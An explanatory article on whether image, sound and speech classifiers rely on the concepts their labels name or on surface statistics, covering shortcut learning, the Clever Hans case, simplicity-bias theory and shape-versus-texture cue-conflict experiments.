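# Do image, sound and speech classifiers use the concepts their labels name, or surface statistics?

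## What it means to classify by a concept or by a surface statistic

A perceptual classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture or a recording and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "waltz" or "angry voice". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples. A network may respond to a feature that accompanied the label in those examples, such as a furry pattern, a band of low frequencies or the acoustics of a particular room, instead of recognising what the label names. Because the labels are ordinary words, people tend to suppose that a program that returns "cat" recognises cats. It is hard to tell whether it does, because accuracy, the usual measure of success, can be the same in both cases.

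### Training and scoring a classifier

Training starts with inputs, each paired with a label from a person, a caption or a medical record. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. For each input it outputs one score per class, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights many thousands of times to reduce the average loss.

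Developers test the trained classifier on examples they kept out of training, usually a random part of the collection called the held-out test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes training as a search for a predictor *f* with low risk, E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], which is the average loss ℓ over inputs X and labels Y drawn from a distribution P. The held-out test then checks performance on new draws from the same P. A good score is evidence that *f* will do well on future inputs from that source, but not that it will do well on inputs from elsewhere or that it arrives at its answers in any particular way.

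Most research on image classification uses one of two network designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses over increasingly wide areas. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported evidence against what they called the shape hypothesis, the long-common account that such networks combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and those parts into cars. In one example, a standard network labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant". The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. From the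 first layer onwards, the processing of each patch can use information from all the others.

Sound usually reaches a classifier as a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time. A program makes one by cutting the recording into short overlapping frames and measuring the energy in each frequency band of each frame. *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals* (Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues, 2018) used 23-millisecond frames and 40 bands spaced on the "mel" scale, which compresses the frequency axis to suit human hearing. Networks designed for images can process spectrograms. Some speech models take in the raw waveform instead.

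### The vocabulary

A concept is the property people mean by a label, such as being a cat or speaking angrily. A surface statistic is a low-level regularity of the input (texture, colour, spectral energy, background noise) that can predict a label without being what the label means. The phrase goes back to Jo and Bengio's *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017). They pointed out that a network can do well on unseen pictures in roughly two ways, by capturing high-level abstractions or by fitting superficial cues that the training and test pictures happen to share.

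A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the cue it relies on changes or disappears. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave a similar definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal one. Under its definition, a correlation between the label and a feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task as intended, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Which features are spurious therefore depends on the intended task, which can't be determined from the images alone. In the survey's running example, the task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds, so the water in the background is spurious. If the user wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and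 the bird would be spurious.

Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A factor introduced by data collection, such as the microphone or the hospital, is called a confound. In causal statistics, the word has a stricter meaning, a common cause of two things. The survey rightly criticizes machine-learning papers for often using "confounder" to mean the shortcut feature itself.

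A texture is an image region, or a stretch of sound, whose statistics stay roughly the same across it. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture, although a single bottle is an object with a shape. For sound, *Exploring the distribution of statistical feature parameters for natural sound textures* gives the example of waves on a pebble beach. Researchers can synthesise a convincing version of such a sound by adjusting random noise until a limited set of its statistics matches the original. This works less well for speech and music because, as *A two-stage spectral model for sound texture perception* notes, the order of events matters to how people hear them. Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's contours and parts, and local shape is the contours and parts visible within a small patch. Both terms apply to sound only by analogy, as patterns on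 the spectrogram.

| Term | Images | Sound | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | being a cat | being a dog's bark | speaking angrily |
| Surface statistic | amount of green in the picture | energy in the lowest frequencies | average loudness of the recording |
| Shortcut | "cow" whenever there is grass | "dog" whenever there is outdoor hum | "happy" whenever there is a cough |
| Confound | the hospital that took the X-ray | the territory where a bird sang | the distance to the microphone |
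| Texture | elephant skin | waves on a beach | the babble of a crowd |
| Global shape | the layout of a whole cat | the order of syllables in a birdsong | the rise and fall of pitch over a sentence |
| Local shape | one ear | one syllable of the song | the pitch movement within one vowel |

Surface statistics and shortcuts overlap but are not the same. A classifier that relies on coughs takes a shortcut, but a cough is a meaningful event and hardly a surface statistic. Nor is it always a mistake to give weight to a surface statistic, since fur is decent evidence of a cat almost anywhere, and loudness is arguably part of what people mean by an angry voice. The classifier goes wrong when it treats the texture or the loudness as the whole definition and ignores the rest of the evidence.

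### Why a high test score leaves the question open

Suppose somebody records a thousand clips of dogs outdoors and a thousand clips of cats indoors, and the outdoor clips carry a faint hum of traffic. One program returns "dog" when it detects barking. Another can detect only the hum and returns "dog" when the hum is present. Both programs score 100% on any held-out fifth of the clips. Collecting ten times as many clips from the same places wouldn't change this, because the programs agree on every clip this source can produce. If somebody then records the dogs indoors and the cats outdoors, the bark detector still scores 100%, but the hum detector scores 0% because it labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

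Real collections are seldom so clean. If 95% of the dogs were outdoors and 95% of the cats indoors, the hum detector would score 95% on held-out clips, beating a bark detector that misses faint barks and scores 90%. After the swap, the hum detector would score 5%. In this case the held-out set does contain evidence of the problem, because the hum detector misclassifies every indoor dog and outdoor cat. Scoring these subgroups separately, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation, would expose it. But someone must have noted where each recording was made and thought that the location might matter.

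Stowell and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they trained classifiers to identify individual birds by song. A territorial bird sings in more or less the same place, so its recordings tend to share the background sound of its territory. They tested the classifiers on recordings made while the bird was silent, where a classifier that relied only on the song should do no better than chance. For chiffchaffs, whose training and test recordings were a day apart, the classifiers reached an AUC of nearly 70%. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random true case above a random false one, so chance is 50%. For tree pipits, whose recordings were weeks apart, AUC fell to chance, presumably because the background had changed.

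A shortcut can even improve a classifier's score. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to only the "happy" utterances in a set of emotional speech recordings. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Anyone choosing between the two models on those figures would pick the one that could use the coughs to identify "happy" speech.

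More than two rules can usually solve a classification task, so a single test may not show which one a classifier uses. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. At least three rules would have solved the task: the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the position in the frame. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched those in training. Varying the size of the objects would have ruled out pixel counting but not position. An out-of-distribution test, meaning one on data that differ systematically from the training data, therefore eliminates only the rules whose predictions are affected by the change it makes.

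The training data and procedure also often don't determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The copies scored about equally on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that altered the inputs, so developers couldn't use the held-out score to choose among them.

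### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission and seems to have been sincere, and an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, which he reports in *Clever Hans*. In tests with numbers on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. For sums, two people each whispered one number in the horse's ear so that neither knew the total, and Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when they knew the answer.

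Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans strained to see past them and sometimes succeeded. With the blinders on, he answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, so discomfort could not explain the failures. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Finally, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

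Researchers borrow the name because these classifiers also give right answers by using a cue that nobody thought to look for, and onlookers take the right answers as proof of the ability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Hans to an image classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, calls any system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem that it is not solving, and asks whether a highly accurate classifier of ballroom music is one. That classifier accepts only ten seconds of audio, as a list of 220,500 numbers, so an experimenter can't ask it how it works and has to vary the input, as Pfungst did. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, apply the name to clinical speech datasets in which a classifier does well on the silences.

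Pfungst's methods closely resemble modern tests. Keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer broke the link between the cue and the right answer, as swapping the dogs' and cats' locations does. Using blinders was a cue-removal test. Asking for 7 while signalling 14 created a cue conflict, in which two cues in one input point to different answers.

### Three things "the model uses the concept" can mean

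People who say that a model uses the concept of a dog may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that some pattern in the model's internal activity distinguishes barks from miaows. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. Even if a probe finds one, the network could still label clips by the hum, without using that pattern.

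A stronger claim is that the decision depends on the property. To test this, an experimenter changes the bark to a miaow, leaves the hum alone and sees whether the label changes. Stowell and colleagues ran a similar test on their birds by adding the background from another bird's territory to each song. This made the classifier clearly worse at identifying chiffchaffs recorded within one season. After they retrained it on songs mixed with many backgrounds, using features better suited to birdsong, the added background no longer had this effect. The retrained classifier could still identify individual birds from background alone about as well as before, but its decisions about songs no longer depended on the background.

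The remaining claim is that the model agrees with people about which cases the label fits, including odd ones. A model can depend on the right sort of evidence and still disagree with people. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) describe networks that return "guitar" with high confidence for an abstract, guitar-like pattern that few people would call a guitar. A claim of agreement should also state the range of cases it covers, since the hum detector agrees with people about every clip in the original collection but not necessarily about other clips. The claim also assumes that people agree with each other, which is more likely for images of cats than for recordings of angry voices. In medicine, agreement may not be the goal, since a hospital might prefer a classifier that is more accurate than its doctors.

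Probes provide evidence about presence, while cue-conflict tests, cue-removal tests and experiments that directly alter a network's internal activity provide evidence about dependence. Tests on new data provide evidence mostly about agreement, and comparisons with human listeners and viewers do so more directly. An audit like Jouaiti and Ma's, which trains fresh classifiers on the silent parts of recordings, can show that the data contained a shortcut, but not whether a model trained on the full recordings used it.

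## Why training can favour surface statistics

Two rules can fit the same training data equally well. Theory and small controlled experiments suggest that training favours the cue a network can extract most easily, sometimes over a more accurate one. Surface statistics are often the easy cues, although shape was easier than texture in one of the experiments below.

### Predictivity and availability

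In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data, so the traffic hum that accompanied 95% of the dogs in the earlier example had a predictivity of 95%. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. A cue may be highly available because it is large, repeats across the picture, or takes little computation to recover. The background of a photograph usually covers more pixels than the bird in front of it, so the background is more available even if it is less predictive.

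A cue's predictivity depends only on the dataset, while its availability also depends on the network. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose with the cue's correlation with the label.

### A classifier with two features

A very small classifier can show how training can favour an easy cue. The label is +1 or −1, and the input is two numbers, a surface feature of size 3 and a concept feature of size 1. Each feature is positive when it indicates +1 and negative when it indicates −1. The classifier multiplies the surface feature by a weight *a* and the concept feature by a weight *b*, adds the results, and answers +1 if the sum is positive.

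Multiplying both inputs by the true label makes a correct cue positive and a wrong cue negative, whatever the label was. If both cues are correct, the example becomes (3, 1), and the classifier labels it correctly when the margin *m* = 3*a* + *b* is above zero. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*m*)), shrinks as the margin grows.

Suppose first that both cues always agree with the label. Every example is then (3, 1), and many pairs of weights classify all of them correctly, including (0, 1), which uses only the concept. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that gradient training on data of this kind drives a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The shortest vector satisfying 3*a* + *b* = 1 points in the same direction as (3, 1),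 so it is (3, 1)/10, or (0.3, 0.1). The concept-only weights (0, 1) also give a margin of 1, but that vector is about three times as long. With the shortest vector, the surface cue contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the margin and the concept only 0.1. If the cues later conflict, the example becomes (−3, 1), the margin is −0.8, and the classifier follows the surface cue.

Now suppose that the surface cue is wrong 10% of the time and the concept never is. Each example pulls the weights in its own direction with strength 1/(1 + e^*m*), where *m* is the margin, so the pull is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right. Training starts from zero weights, so every margin is zero and every example pulls with strength one half. The average surface value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 and the average concept value is 1, so a first step of size 1 takes the surface weight to 1.2 and the concept weight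 to 0.5. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses the same kind of model and gives the general condition for this bias, which is that the size of the spurious feature times (2 × its predictivity − 1) must exceed the size of the core feature. Here, 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is more than 1.

After that step the margin is 4.1 on ordinary examples and −3.1 on the exceptions. An ordinary example now pulls with strength 0.016 and an exception with strength 0.96. Although the exceptions are outnumbered nine to one, their total pull is larger, so the surface weight starts to fall while the concept weight keeps rising. With steps of size 1, the classifier gets the exceptions right after ten steps. The maximum-margin weights must now satisfy both 3*a* + *b* ≥ 1 and −3*a* + *b* ≥ 1, and the shortest pair that does so is (0, 1). The trained weights approach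 this pair only in direction, because the surface weight settles at about 0.37 while the concept weight grows without end.

When two cues are equally accurate, the classifier relies more on the larger one. Early in training, it does so even if the larger cue is less accurate. Some of that influence remains if the developer stops training early or penalises large weights.

The example is a poor guide to deep networks in other respects. Its classifier receives the concept as a ready-made number, whereas a deep network has to construct a concept like "cat" from pixels. Hermann and colleagues also found linear models nearly unbiased in their own experiments, probably because their data differed from the example's. Their cues were noisy, so one set of weights was best, and enlarging a cue only reduces the weight it needs. In the example, a cue's size determines the outcome only when the cues predict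 the label equally well or training is incomplete.

### Simplicity bias

"Simplicity bias" is the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple functions. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. If all the positive examples lie above zero on some scale and all the negative ones below, a single threshold separates them, but if the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four thresholds.

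In their main synthetic dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers, one of the simple kind and 49 of the five-band kind. Each number was a cue that predicted the label perfectly on its own. To measure how much the trained networks relied on a cue, the researchers replaced its values with values from other examples, which breaks its link with the label. Scrambling the simple cue in this way reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex cues did not change their answers. The networks could use the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the researchers removed the simple one.

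The result also held for crude composite images, which Shah and colleagues made by stacking handwritten digits above small photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The bias could also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. When the simple cue was only 95% predictive and the complex cues were perfectly predictive, small networks still used the simple cue and scored about 95%.

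This is more extreme than the two-feature model, in which the concept still received a weight of 0.1. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, training puts nearly all the weight on the simple cue even when that cue separates the classes by a much smaller distance. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) reports a similar effect in images, where patterns too faint for people to see became shortcuts because a linear rule could separate them.

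Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for the source of such preferences in untrained networks. They generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained probes to identify each property from the activity of networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to identify, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same after training, and the harder property of each pair sometimes became more difficult to identify than it had been before.

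That order is evidence against equating "easy" with "surface". The networks here preferred shape to texture, while networks trained on photographs have often preferred texture. The hard cues in these experiments aren't concepts either. A five-band pattern is harder to learn than a single threshold, but it is no closer to the meaning of a word. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious cues in real data are the simple ones, and the synthetic experiments can't test that.

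### When availability beats predictivity

Hermann and Lampinen also made the easy cue less reliable than the hard one. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but detecting it required an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two inputs differ and can't be determined from either one alone. A five-layer network already preferred the easy, linear cue when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time. The training set had only 256 examples, so part of the preference may reflect how much data an XOR rule takes to learn.

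The later experiments by Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples and a better baseline, an ideal classifier. Even an ideal classifier gives some weight to the worse of two correlated cues, so they defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's. They fixed the core cue's predictivity at 90% and varied the shortcut's predictivity and amplification. When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times, they over-relied on it even when its predictivity was only 85%, and deeper networks did so more. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation (a function applied to each unit's output, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) was enough to produce a bias.

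They supported this with a calculation for very wide two-layer networks. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amplifications of two cues and μ₁ and μ₂ measure how far each cue separates the classes, the direction of the bias depends on the sign of (*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²)(*a*₁ − *a*₂). A positive sign means a bias towards the more available cue, and the sign is always positive when the cues are equally predictive. A linear network shows no such bias. The derivation assumes little noise and approximates the network's similarity function with a quadratic, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

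For photographs, they trained an 18-layer convolutional network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using images in which the bird itself was 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell far more than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy rose again when they shrank the background or removed its colour. This is the most useful of these results for real images, because they changed the availability of a natural cue and found the predicted effect.

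### Frequency shortcuts in photographs

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high ones carry fine detail. Jo and Bengio removed some frequencies from small photographs to change their surface statistics while leaving the objects recognisable. One version of the dataset kept only the lower frequencies. Another deleted a random tenth of the frequencies, the same tenth in every picture. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested each network on all the versions.

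| Training pictures | Error on unfiltered pictures | Error with low frequencies only | Error with a random tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random tenth removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Missing information can't explain the ordinary network's 23.4% error on low-frequency pictures, because a network trained on such pictures had an error of only 7.1%. The ordinary network depended on detail that the task didn't require. A 92-layer network had nearly the same gaps, and the gaps were smaller for pictures of house numbers. But with ten classes, a 23.4% error still means the network was right about three times out of four, so it depended only partly on frequency statistics. Jo and Bengio doubted that training on all three versions taught the network concepts, even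 though it nearly closed the gap. But if a gap is evidence for their hypothesis, closing the gap should count at least a little against the hypothesis.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, trained networks on synthetic images in which one class contained only a single band of frequencies. The networks learned that class first whether its band was the lowest or the highest. The order of learning therefore depended on how distinctive the band was, contrary to a common view that networks learn low frequencies first.

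They then looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough to trigger a particular label, in networks trained on ten classes of photograph. They ranked frequencies by how much the loss rose when they removed each one, then filtered every test picture to keep only the top 5% for a given class. With the zebra frequencies, an 18-layer network still labelled 80% of zebras correctly, but it also labelled 12% of the other pictures "zebra". After training on images with altered textures, a network of the same design learned a shortcut for Siamese cats based on shape. With the Siamese cat frequencies, it labelled 98% of Siamese cats correctly, but it also labelled 55% of the other pictures "Siamese cat". A surface statistic based on frequencies can therefore carry information about shape as well as texture.

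The filtering test shows that a few frequencies are enough for a label, but not that the network ignores the others when the picture is intact. Wang and colleagues' test on new images is less persuasive. They counted "zebra" as the right answer for a horse, and took the networks' near-total failure as a sign that the networks rely too much on stripes. But most people would fail that test too, because stripes are a large part of what makes an animal a zebra.

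### Theory from 2026

The two-feature model suggests that examples where the surface cue fails eventually lead a classifier to use the concept. Recent theoretical work examines when this holds for networks that must learn to detect the concept themselves.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network whose correct rule is the XOR of two inputs. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label except in a share λ of cases. Early in training, the weights for the XOR and the shortcut grow by a similar factor at each step, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network fits the majority of examples, where the shortcut matches the label, those examples' influence on the weights shrinks exponentially, and the growth of the XOR weights slows with it. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as the number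 of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare. In simulations with 100 inputs, the XOR cue stayed suppressed at 10% exceptions but overtook the shortcut when exceptions were common enough. The shortcut didn't disappear, and separate groups of neurons carried the two cues. In a simplified one-neuron version, the XOR cue grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. Exceptions therefore help, but training may end before they have helped enough. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how the same mechanism can overcome the bias in capable models, because the exceptions supply a growing share of the gradient once a network has fully learned the shortcut.

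Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, so the preferred rule can depend on the amount of data. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to state and half a bit per example to correct, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits to state and needs no correction. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to 2,000 examples, and the shape rule does after that. If the colour rule made no errors, it would give the shorter description for any amount of data.

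In tests on coloured handwritten digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues closely matched the theory's predictions (a correlation of 0.976). Some images also carried watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from colour to the digit's shape, and then from shape to the watermarks, which were another shortcut. The theory estimates how hard each rule is to learn from how quickly a network learns it, so it predicts when a network will switch but doesn't explain why colour was easy to learn.

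### Data, objective, optimiser or architecture

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Wang and colleagues call frequency shortcuts data-driven, because networks of different designs shared some of them and a vision transformer could use frequencies selected for a convolutional network. One can test this view by changing the data while keeping the network and training procedure fixed, as Jo and Bengio did by training on all three versions. But when several cues predict the label perfectly, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the data alone can't determine which one the network uses.

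The training objective contributes because it scores only how well the network fits the labels. Once the network has fitted them using a shortcut, learning a second cue can improve the score only slightly. An experiment could isolate this effect by changing only the loss function. The proofs suggest that the exact choice of loss matters less than one might expect, since Shah and colleagues proved their result for the hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example has a sufficient margin, and LaBonte and Muthukumar proved theirs for the logistic loss.

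The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is harder to separate from the architecture. One way is to draw weights at random, keep the networks that happen to fit the training data, and see which cue they use. If they favour the easy cue as often as trained networks do, the optimiser isn't the cause. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises an argument along these lines, that even random networks lean towards simple functions because of activation functions such as ReLU. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes how this bias starts to disappear in deep networks with certain other activation functions when the random weights are large. Hermann and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that architecture contributes. They held the data and initial weights fixed, replaced linear units with nonlinear ones, and saw the bias grow.

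The best-supported account combines these explanations. The data determine which cues would work, the architecture and initial weights make some of them easier to extract, and gradient descent on a loss that shrinks as predictions improve favours the cues learned first. How much each factor contributes in a large network trained on photographs or speech is unknown. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why earlier experiments used partly artificial data. Such data let experimenters set exactly how well a cue such as a digit's colour predicts the label, which nobody knows for a cue such as "cat shape" in a million photographs.

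## Images whose shape and texture disagree

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur both indicate "cat", so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a network used. A cue-conflict image separates them by combining the shape of one category with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues produced the best-known set, which includes a cat with elephant skin, and tested people and networks on it.

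### The cue-conflict experiment

The first experiment removed texture altogether. People and four convolutional networks identified objects in 160 photographs, in silhouettes of the same objects, and in drawings that kept only the edges. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edge drawings. But the networks had learned from ImageNet, which contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, so they may have failed only because these kinds of pictures were unfamiliar. Conflict images reduce this problem because they keep more of the statistics of natural photographs.

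To make these images, the researchers chose 16 everyday categories: five animals (such as cats and elephants), five vehicles (such as trucks and bicycles) and six common objects (such as clocks and bottles). For each category they collected ten photographs of an object on a white background and three pictures of a texture, replacing any that at least one of the four networks misclassified. They then combined objects and textures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until the activity it produces in a neural network resembles that of the object photograph in layout and that of the texture picture in overall statistics. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

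Ten people took the test. Each trial showed a fixation square, then the image for 300 milliseconds (200 according to the paper's appendix), then a burst of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain, which made the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's categories into the same 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

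The score is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and N_texture is the number that match the texture's. The four networks were AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012) and three deeper successors.

| Observer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
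| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Two further groups saw the same images with different instructions. People told to report the shape gave almost the same answers as the earlier group, and people told to report the texture still favoured shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find shape very hard to ignore, but they may instead have been unable to recognise many of the textures. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reanalysed the data in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that the group told to report texture was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The human score of 95.9% may therefore partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognise.

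### Answers that match neither cue

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answers match the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%. Its shape bias is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. A model whose answers match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score, although 90% of its answers match neither.

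Even people often give the omitted answers, which match neither shape nor texture. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) lists how often each of ten human observers named the shape in conflict images. The figures range from 62% to 86% and average about 78%. If the ratio of shape to texture answers is 95.9 to 4.1, texture accounts for only about 3% of all answers, and roughly a fifth match neither.

The score can also rise without the model using shape much more. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained mainly to detect how far a picture had been rotated.

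| Training task | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the category | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Detecting rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The second network's shape bias is ten points higher, mainly because its labels matched the texture less often. They matched the shape in hardly any more images.

### Texture inside the outline only

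Style transfer spreads the new texture over the background as well as the object. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) instead used 40 object silhouettes, each filled with the texture of something else and set on a plain background. One was a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The paper tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, with all 1,000 ImageNet categories as possible answers.

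The network's first choice matched the shape in 5 of the 40 images and the texture in 4. The formula above gives a shape bias of 56%, although the first choice matched neither in the other 31 images. For an airplane filled with otter fur, the network's top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) later summarised the result in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* as showing that the networks classified by texture, which is a stronger claim than these counts support.

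The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training photographs, since a sofa can have any upholstery while a leopard's fur varies little. Texture is therefore more predictive for leopards than for sofas. They also suggest that manufactured objects have more distinctive local parts, such as the claw of a hammer.

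Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar control using silhouettes filled with textures. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style-transfer images. This may be because a texture is more available when it covers the whole picture, though the two kinds of image also differ in other ways.

Baker's group also tested pictures with unusual surfaces or none at all:

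- **Glass figurines.** Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 gave the right first answer for any of 20 photographs. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for a shark and a grand piano, but failed on five more glass pianos.
- **Outlines.** Neither network's first answer was right for any of 40 line drawings. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top five answers for 19 of them, perhaps because photographs of envelopes also have thin dark lines on white.
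- **Black silhouettes.** VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40. When the researchers coloured the silhouettes red, the number fell to 9, and for white silhouettes on black it was 7.

The silhouettes contain no texture that could identify the object, so the successes must have come from the contour. To test whether VGG-19 used global or local shape, the researchers made two altered versions of each of six silhouettes that it had classified correctly. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but preserved most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the global shape but gave it a sawtooth edge.

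| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in top five | People, after one second's viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% correct |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% correct |

The opposite patterns are striking, but they come from only six images. Rearranging the parts did have some effect, since the network gave the correct label about 2.3 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact. The sawtooth edge also adds a misleading local cue. The network often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so this test was partly another conflict between cues, here global shape and something like fur. The experiment is good evidence that local contours outweighed global shape in this network, but weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the network didn't represent global shape at all.

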